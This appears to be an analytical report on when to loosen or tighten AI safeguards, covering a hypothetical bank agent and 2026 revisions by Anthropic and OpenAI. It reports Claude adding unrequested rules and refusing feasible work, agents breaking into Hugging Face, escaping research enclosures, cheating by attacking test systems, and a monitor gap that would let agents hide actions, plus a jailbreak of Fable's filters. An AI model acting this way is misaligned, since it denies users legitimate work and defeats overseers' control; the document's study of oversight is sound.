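The method needs the operator's initial confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. It assumes nothing about how often such a fault would cause one, and uses whichever failure rate makes the prediction most pessimistic. A fault with a very high rate would probably have caused a mishap already, and one with a very low rate would hardly affect the prediction, so the worst case lies in between. If the operator began with 90 percent confidence and plans five times as much use as the system has had so far, the worst case is a fault that had about a 30 percent chance of causing a mishap by now. The chance of completing the planned use without a mishap is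 then 94 percent.

Bishop and colleagues calculate how much initial confidence an operator needs for steps of different sizes.

| Size of next step, compared with all use so far | Initial confidence needed to be 95 percent sure of no mishap | Initial confidence needed to be 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 50 percent | 86 percent |
| The same again | 82 percent | 96 percent |
| 5 times | 92 percent | 98 percent |
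| 100 times | 95 percent | 99 percent |

A clean record provides much of the confidence needed for a small step, but it adds almost nothing when the step is 100 times larger than everything so far, so the operator has to have been sure already. If the bank began with 82 percent confidence and its agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a mishap, it can run another 3,000 and, if those are also clean, 6,000 more. About 13 such doublings would take it past 20 million tasks, the yearly total after a full release.

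Growth shortens the horizon quickly. With a fixed number of cars and a multiple of five, an operator with one clean year could be confident about the next five. If it had been adding cars at a steady rate, the same record would cover only about a year and a half, because more cars would be on the road. Suppose instead that five vehicles run for two years before a factory begins to add ten a month. The horizon drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month in the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months, which leaves more time to react to bad news.

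The calculation assumes that the operator notices every mishap. If the monitor misses half of them at random, 3,000 clean tasks count as only 1,500, and the next step must be proportionately smaller. A single mishap also removes all the confidence. The method therefore doesn't suit wrong refunds, which the bank expects, but it could apply to a disaster such as the agent emptying someone's savings.

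A more basic difficulty is justifying the initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a complex machine-learning system has no dangerous faults. They see more hope in simple safety devices that someone can check thoroughly. For the bank, that might be a few lines of ordinary code that stop the agent from moving more than $1,000 a day from any account. Careful engineering can also make people too confident. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further cases where safety assessments made before operation may prove badly wrong.

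The record also counts only while the system and its use stay the same, or if the operator can show that any change has not made the system less safe. This may be the hardest condition to meet because AI developers replace their models often. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The bank should therefore log what went wrong in each failure as well as the number of failures.

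### Rules for changing a safeguard

A bank can do this arithmetic correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if it chooses the test after seeing the results. Before the pilot starts, it should write down its triggers for changing the safeguards, including one for how well the monitor works. For example, it might loosen the safeguards only after 6,000 tasks with no confirmed harm, and only if reviewers have caught at least 40 of 50 planted cases.

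The evidence for a change should also be new. If the bank tries ten filter settings on its old records and keeps the one that performs best, its choice will partly reflect luck. Lanotte, who studies automated systems that propose changes to their own rules, would adopt a proposed rule only after it had passed a test on events that occurred after the rule was chosen. Lanotte also limits the chance of error over the whole series of changes, because each test, like each look at a pilot's results, is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect.

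Gradual loosening is easy to overlook. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses on its customer-facing agents, with one list of permitted kinds of request and another of forbidden ones. After deployment, the filter first runs in shadow mode, and Uber adds legitimate requests missing from the permitted list. These additions are sensible because no list written in advance can cover everything customers ask. But each one loosens the filter slightly, and attackers send requests too. A bank that did the same should rerun a fixed set of attacks after every few additions.

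Changing one safeguard at a time lets the bank tell which change caused a problem. It also limits the damage when safeguards overlap. Suppose the bank's classifier and its employee each independently stop 90 percent of harmful cancellations. Together they let through 1 percent. Without the employee, 10 percent get through, and without either, all of them do. To save time, the bank could test both changes at once by randomly assigning accounts to four groups, but one group would have neither safeguard.

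Tightening should require much less evidence than loosening. In the example, a dangerous agent takes harmful actions 20 times as often as a safe one, so each confirmed harmful action multiplies the odds of danger by 20. If the bank loosened when *p* was 2.4 percent, one such action raises *p* to 33 percent. Even a complaint with a 50 percent chance of being genuine raises it to roughly 18 percent, well above the threshold. The bank needed more than 2,000 clean tasks to justify loosening, but one credible report is enough to restore the check while someone investigates. Restoring it after every rumour would annoy customers and teach staff to ignore alarms, so the bank should decide in advance what makes a report credible.

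The bank should also test restoring the employee's check before it needs to do so. Switching the check back on takes minutes if employees are still available to do it, but might take months if the bank has moved them to other work. A rehearsal would reveal this problem, and the bank could keep a few trained staff until it had enough evidence that the looser setting worked.

Finally, the bank should not weaken its monitoring when it loosens a restriction. Suppose that removing the employee's check doubles harmful actions from 8 to 16, and that the bank also cuts its review staff, so that reviewers catch 25 percent of harmful actions instead of 50. They will find four harmful actions both before and after the change. Changing the definition of harm could hide an increase in the same way. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an automated taxiing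 system with a safeguard that disengages its machine-learning perception when the vehicle strays too far off position. Operators later let the vehicle stray further before the safeguard acts. The paper recommends that failures still be counted against the original limit, since relaxing the limit would otherwise lower the count by itself. Lanotte similarly warns that software that can rewrite its own rules can eliminate violations by weakening the rules.

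### Tightening quickly

A team that has decided to tighten needs measures more targeted than shutting the system down, or it may hesitate to act. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, list options for developers who discover a serious danger after release. They borrowed much of their approach from cybersecurity.

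| Type of correction | Tools |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| Restrict frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users, or applications built on the model |
| Restrict capabilities | Shorten the text the model can take into account, reset sessions, filter outputs, stop users from retraining the model, try to remove a dangerous ability, limit how many users one copy serves, limit how far the model can act alone |
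| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review |

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to set the triggers beforehand and to decide who may act on them. Software should act automatically when failures happen too fast for people, and people should be able to act when no trigger has fired. The authors did not recommend how to divide that authority, but they asked developers to consider how widely to share it, citing as one example Toyota, which let any worker on the line stop production. Customers who depend on the model for something critical should have a fallback, and their contracts should warn that they may need it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model within three days,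 but few customers relied on either. The authors feared that developers would be more reluctant to withdraw a model that many businesses relied on.

In one hypothetical scenario, a company greatly raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour after a long period of safe use. Customers had been trying to build agents, but these ran out of prompts within minutes. Under the higher limit the agents work, and people soon use some of them to destabilise a government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit, except for approved critical customers, and spends several months putting other protections in place before lifting it again. Nobody could run such agents for long during the period of safe use, so that period provided no evidence about what they would do.

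By 2026 developers were using several of these tools routinely. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a news report from that July, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and how OpenAI offered selected organisations "trusted access", its term for a list of approved users. The framework covers only models that a developer has released and still hosts, so it didn't apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face from an internal OpenAI test, and it doesn't work for models with published weights.

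### Whether caution deserves the benefit of the doubt

Those who favour precaution argue for keeping the restriction when the evidence is unclear, because a developer can still loosen it later but may be unable to repair the harm from loosening it too soon. They can add that the company making the decision usually gets most of the benefit of loosening, while other people bear much of the loss. For the bank, that would justify a lower threshold than one based on its own accounts.

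Critics such as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein answer that restrictions also cause harm. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would, if applied consistently, forbid many restrictions too. The bank's employee may take a day to approve a cancellation, and a fraudster might collect another payment from the customer in that time. That loss can be just as permanent, and it is harder to see because nobody records it as an effect of the safeguard.

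The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, unable to tell a defender from an attacker, blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on their own computers. *Fortune* (2026) later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which, according to Hugging Face, "refused a large part of that work".

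The episode was less damaging than some accounts suggest. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own systems and used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, not to stop it as the headline of CNA's report suggests. With AI, the staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days, though they don't report how much time they lost to the refusals. Switching models also kept the stolen credentials in the log on their own systems. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

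Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, argues that such restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage as long as attackers can use other capable models. If an attacker can run GLM-5.2 at home, a restriction on Fable prevents less harm, so loosening it would do less harm. But defenders can use GLM-5.2 too, so the restriction also hinders them less. The size of both effects depends on how much better Fable is than the alternatives, and there is no measurement of that from this episode.

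The *B*/*L* rule can accommodate both sides, because the benefit of removing a restriction includes ending any harm it causes. Suppose delayed cancellations cost the bank's customers $100,000 on top of the $100,000 in staff time. *B* then doubles, and the threshold rises from 5 to 10 percent. With the monitor that catches half of harmful actions, *p* was 9.3 percent, so the bank should now loosen the restriction instead of holding it. The precautionary side can reply that if *L* omits half of the harm to customers, correcting it brings the threshold back to 5 percent. The bank therefore has to count both kinds of harm, and once it has, it has no need to favour caution again.

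The bank can often avoid the dispute by loosening safeguards for only some people. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst also quoted by CNA, says developers should replace blanket refusals with controlled access instead of abandoning safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the break-in, too late to help with the first analysis. Developers would need to vet likely defenders in advance, but vetting can admit an impostor and tends to overlook small organisations.

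## How AI developers revised safeguards in 2026

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and its successors at least five times, and OpenAI twice paused and restarted the training of its most capable models. Both companies also exempted vetted users from some filters. When they announced these changes, they usually gave figures for how often a filter would interrupt people's work, but seldom for how many harmful requests it would miss.

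### A deliberately cautious launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with visible filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user saw a notice. The biology and chemistry filter blocked most requests on those subjects, including harmless ones. Anthropic said it had set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. It expected the filters to affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, based on early data.

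This was a forecast of average inconvenience, which could be low even if some users were heavily affected. If 2 percent of sessions are about biology and nearly all of them fall back, biologists get almost no use out of the new model, but their sessions add only about 2 percentage points to the total. The figure also included requests that the filters correctly blocked.

Anthropic reported attempts to break the filters rather than a similar forecast of how many harmful requests would get through. It had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable single-message harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak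 in a short first test, so Anthropic already had some evidence that a determined attacker might succeed.

Users soon ran into false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, the filter passed the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that people joked that Fable refused to explain how babies are made. Anthropic learned where to look for mistakes from stories like these, but couldn't tell from them how common the mistakes were.

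### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which applied to requests that seemed to be about developing advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, that the safeguard would reduce the quality of answers without notifying the user. According to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the possible methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimates that the safeguard affected about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

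Researchers objected immediately, mostly to the secrecy. Academics who wanted to measure Fable's abilities could not trust their results if Anthropic might be weakening some of the answers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds that customers worried they had paid for a model that was not doing what they expected.

Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model sooner with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice,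 as it did for cybersecurity and biology.

Outsiders could hardly check the claim about false positives, because users can't report a safeguard's mistake if they don't know it intervened. Hiding the safeguard largely removed user complaints, which were one of the few sources of evidence about Fable's filters that Anthropic did not control. Anthropic made the change in response to criticism, without any new measurement of harm or error. It kept the restriction itself, although Willison would have preferred it to drop that too.

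The secrecy later caused problems. KultureGeek's *Anthropic nie que son IA Claude soit entraînée à saboter le travail* recounts that on 24 November Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who does contract work for Anthropic, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research. Another founder said that Claude had quietly added rules to his company's code that ignored some of its users' preferences. Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anything. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some of the complaints to Claude being too cautious. Arbus said that in long tasks Claude sometimes writes rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it could do.

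Anthropic's tests make this plausible. According to iXBT's report on the system card for Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, the model gave up on open-ended research tasks without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1.

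But Anthropic had also limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities during training, including its ability to improve the design of language models, so that in those areas it performs about as well as the weaker Opus 5.5. A researcher whose task stops halfway can't tell from the conversation whether the cause is this limit, excessive caution, an ordinary error or another hidden filter. Arbus asked users to send in session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate. This may settle individual cases, but only Anthropic can check them.

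### The bypass and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also describes this technique as the reason for the controls.

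The government had grounds for concern even if the results were modest. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and somebody had got past them within days. On 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic could rule out that the same technique would also unlock more dangerous abilities, and the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid would be hard to undo. If the model were suspended while experts investigated, its users would lose access for a few weeks.

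Anthropic considered the bypass minor. When it gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable had found. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only the safety margin, which covers probably harmless requests. Alberto says in *Fable is Back* that the company had already made this argument to the government before the controls, and that the government didn't like it.

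The comparison with other models is good evidence that an attacker could have found elsewhere everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder targets, because it covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic's classification of the bypass as within the safety margin is also debatable, because the same post gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, a category one step closer to harm.

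Anthropic tightened the filter by training a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic admitted that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

The 99 percent figure measures sensitivity, which these announcements rarely report, but it covers only one technique. The developers already knew that technique when they trained the classifier, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier catches unfamiliar ones. Attackers can also retry. If the filter blocks exactly 99 percent of attempts and its misses are random, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic responds that what gets through may not be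 detailed enough to help an attacker.

This time an outside body, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion carries some weight because CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, but we have it through Anthropic and without an error rate. If the old safeguards were already so strong, it is also unclear how much safety the new ones added in return for the extra false positives.

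The dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start adding protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has proposed no comparable trigger for loosening a filter.

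### Narrowing the biology filter

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the method. The company rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from to specify harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on them. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

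Anthropic relaxed the safeguards on the topics that looked safest, so Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a drug or make a weapon.

The evidence that the change was harmless is weaker than the 85 percent reduction in blocked requests suggests. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no rate in its announcement. Suppose the old filter blocked 10,000 requests, including 20 harmful ones, and the new one blocks 1,500. The reduction is 85 percent whether those 1,500 include all 20 harmful requests or only ten.

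Anthropic could have published a more useful figure by having biologists read a random 3,000 of the 8,500 requests that only the old filter blocked. If they found nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the harmful share below about 1 in 1,000, or at most eight or nine of the 8,500. Anthropic may have done something similar internally.

Still, the change was probably sensible. Someone who wants to make a weapon gains little from learning what a protein is, which any textbook explains. According to Anthropic, launching with a broad filter and refining it afterwards also gave everyone else the model weeks or months earlier than if the company had waited for a better filter. The main uncertainty is about requests near the new boundary, because people with harmful aims try to make theirs look like ordinary research.

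### Narrowing the cybersecurity filter

The next change came on 1 September with a new model, Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reports a 60 percent reduction in cybersecurity false positives, and later says that users of its coding product can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include requests that the filter was right to block.

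Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Anthropic does not say how much of the reduction came from this change and how much from better filtering. If 45 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for requests to find vulnerabilities, allowing those requests would account for 45 of the 60 interventions that disappeared, and better filtering for only 15. The comparison is also with the previous filter on Fable 5, which Anthropic had tightened in July. If July's change raised interventions by half, a cut of 60 percent leaves them only 40 percent below where they were at launch.

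Two months after training a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, Anthropic permitted most of that behaviour. The change is consistent with the company's argument in June that finding such vulnerabilities was routine defensive work and that weaker models could do it. Blocking it also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face had discovered in July. But an attacker could use Fable to find a flaw and another model to exploit it, which matters if Fable finds flaws that other models miss.

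Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. The advantage is therefore modest but real, and attackers could benefit from it as well as defenders.

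Before the September release, two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity filter, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks on it. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is better support than the August announcement offered for biology, but it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

Commercial pressure also influenced the revisions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes a founder whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because the filters kept interrupting them. Their frustration is legitimate evidence of a safeguard's drawbacks. But unhappy customers can leave, while people who would be harmed by a request the filters miss have no comparable way to object beforehand.

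On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If all these percentages are comparable, which is doubtful, the cybersecurity filter now intervenes 84 percent less often than before September, and the biology filter 91 percent less often than at launch. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the underlying model before release, but testing a model's capabilities does not measure what its filters miss.

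| Change in 2026 | What prompted it | Outside check | Reported effect on harmless requests | Reported effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June: hidden safeguard made visible | Public criticism | None reported | No figure | No figure |
| 1 July: cybersecurity filter tightened | Amazon's bypass and the export controls | CAISI tested the safeguards | More false positives, no figure | Over 99 percent blocked, for one technique |
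| 7 August: biology filter narrowed | Complaints, and a plan announced at launch | Experts commented on the rules | About 85 percent fewer fallbacks | No figure |
| 1 September: cybersecurity filter narrowed | Customers' feedback | Two organisations and Gray Swan attacked the filter | About 60 percent fewer interventions | No critical jailbreak found |
| 9 November: both filters narrowed | No particular event | Three organisations tested the model | About 55 percent fewer blocks overall | "As robust" as before, no figure |

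At launch, Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and it did. It did not say what result would stop it from narrowing a filter. In adaptive management terms, it had an objective for inconvenience but none for missed harm, so its published results could show that it had reduced inconvenience but could hardly show that its filters missed too much harm.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

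OpenAI first changed how it used its models internally. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack OpenAI was slow to trace to itself, the company stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a limited way of executing code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume.

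The company also replaced a monitoring system that had covered only the research it considered riskiest. In the new system, small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions and any available reasoning. For example, an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an unfamiliar server may be doing something that neither step would reveal on its own. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored model.

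If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did this before it had finished its tests, as a precautionary rule would recommend.

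By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

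On 18 August OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of good behaviour before that restart, and it published some on 1 September. In one test, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, although in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation Astra did attack targets outside its task. OpenAI's announcement mentions no outside review of the decision to restart.

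The second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October, which puts the start at about 20 September. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause.)

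OpenAI gathered better evidence this time by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access for training its most capable models. The ban is probably more useful than any single fix, because it limits what an agent can do even if the monitor misses it. OpenAI also reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there was a difficult one.

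The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored without ever setting off the 30-minute rule. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

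It would help to know how many of the vulnerabilities the reviewers found had also been found by OpenAI's own agents. The larger the overlap, the fewer undiscovered flaws are likely to remain. After reviewing past records, OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its earlier monitoring had apparently missed much of this activity, or at least had not led anyone to act on it.

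### Astra's launch and the Daybreak tiers

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, much as Anthropic had with Fable 5. But OpenAI also reported that Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, down from 41 percent for Sol. These figures don't include the effect of the classifiers that act as a second layer. The test consists of attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so the share for new attacks is probably higher.

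OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities from ordinary users. It gave access first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specially for security research, including writing exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

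TechRadar also gives OpenAI's figures for how often each model complied with a set of security requests, which it could not verify.

| Model and access | Requests complied with |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

These are probably the riskier requests that Red exists for. TechRadar describes them as typical requests from defenders, but then Blue would refuse 98 percent of what defenders ask and be almost useless to the people OpenAI recommends it to. If the requests are the riskier kind, Blue hardly relaxes the rules on exploits, and nearly all the loosening on such requests comes with the move from Blue to Red.

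A defender can use compliance rates to decide which tier to apply for. The rates don't show how much harm the programme might do, because a model that complies with 95 percent of requests will comply as readily for an impostor as for an honest researcher. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to estimate how many impostors pass its vetting. It could submit test applications under false identities, much like the bank's planted cases.

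### Restricting subjects and restricting users

Anthropic's changes to Fable mostly narrowed what it blocks, while Daybreak widens the group OpenAI admits. The two approaches distribute benefits and risks differently. Suppose a filter blocks a request that 2,000 of the bank's customers make to its agent each month, and 20 of them are fraudsters. If the bank removes the block, it helps 1,980 honest customers and all 20 fraudsters, or 99 honest customers for each fraudster. If it admits only vetted customers, and the vetting passes 60 percent of honest applicants and one fraudster in 20, it helps 1,188 honest customers and one fraudster.

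Vetting is therefore attractive when a single misuse can do great damage. It becomes less attractive once fraudsters learn what vetted access is worth and start forging documents or stealing accounts. If five of them get in, the bank helps about 240 honest customers for each fraudster. Vetting also costs money for every applicant and leaves out 792 honest customers, who are likely to include those with the least time for paperwork. For a question about proteins, narrowing the filter makes far more sense than vetting, because a harmful user gains almost nothing.

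The two developers now combine the approaches in similar ways. Anthropic answers elementary biology questions for everyone and reserves professional biology for members of its Life Sciences Verification Program. All the other safeguards still apply to members, so a vetted biologist can't use the model to write exploits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the company had expanded this program and its cybersecurity equivalent. OpenAI also applies a stricter version of Astra's rules to accounts that it considers high-risk. This doesn't affect most customers, but a banned attacker can open a new account, and Anthropic has seen distillers use thousands of fake ones.

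Restricting who can use a model makes mistakes easier to reverse. If a vetted customer misuses the model, the developer can close one account, whereas correcting a filter that is too narrow means retraining it and interrupting everyone. The developer also knows who its vetted users are and can watch a few hundred of them more closely than millions of unvetted ones. That advantage shrinks when users get access through intermediaries. OpenAI now lets approved security companies build its specialised models into products for their own clients, so its protection against misuse depends partly on how carefully those companies choose and monitor their clients.

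Anthropic has also tried limiting the tasks a model can be used for. Business customers outside its cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives them some of the model's defensive value without letting them make arbitrary requests. An attacker might still use the product to scan someone else's published code, but wouldn't get the model's help writing an exploit.

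Restrictions on users also require a system for checking identity, which the developer has to build before an emergency. The export controls of 12 June applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to identify those users, its American customers could have kept using Fable 5 during the 19 days it was unavailable to everyone.

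## Cases where restrictions were loosened too soon

It is too early to know whether Anthropic or OpenAI eased any of their 2026 safeguards too far. Three older cases are easier to judge because they went wrong and were investigated. Uber removed one of the two people from its self-driving test cars, California let the robotaxi company Cruise expand in San Francisco, and OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts. Loosening clearly contributed to the harm in only some of these cases, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have realised it was loosening anything.

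### Uber's second operator

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car it used to test automated driving. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other took notes on a laptop about what the car did. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. Uber's reasons were that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person and that one operator per car would let it run more cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash that followed.

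Neither reason concerned how safely the cars drove, though Uber did have some evidence about that. Apart from the fatal crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. By March 2018 the fleet had also driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. But much of this record came from cars with two people in them. Even if it had all come from cars with one person, by the rule of three, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian are compatible with hitting one every 17,000 trips.

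Uber had already given up other protections. The cars were Volvos with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's own system provided less protection. When a situation called for very hard braking, it waited one second without alerting anyone, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

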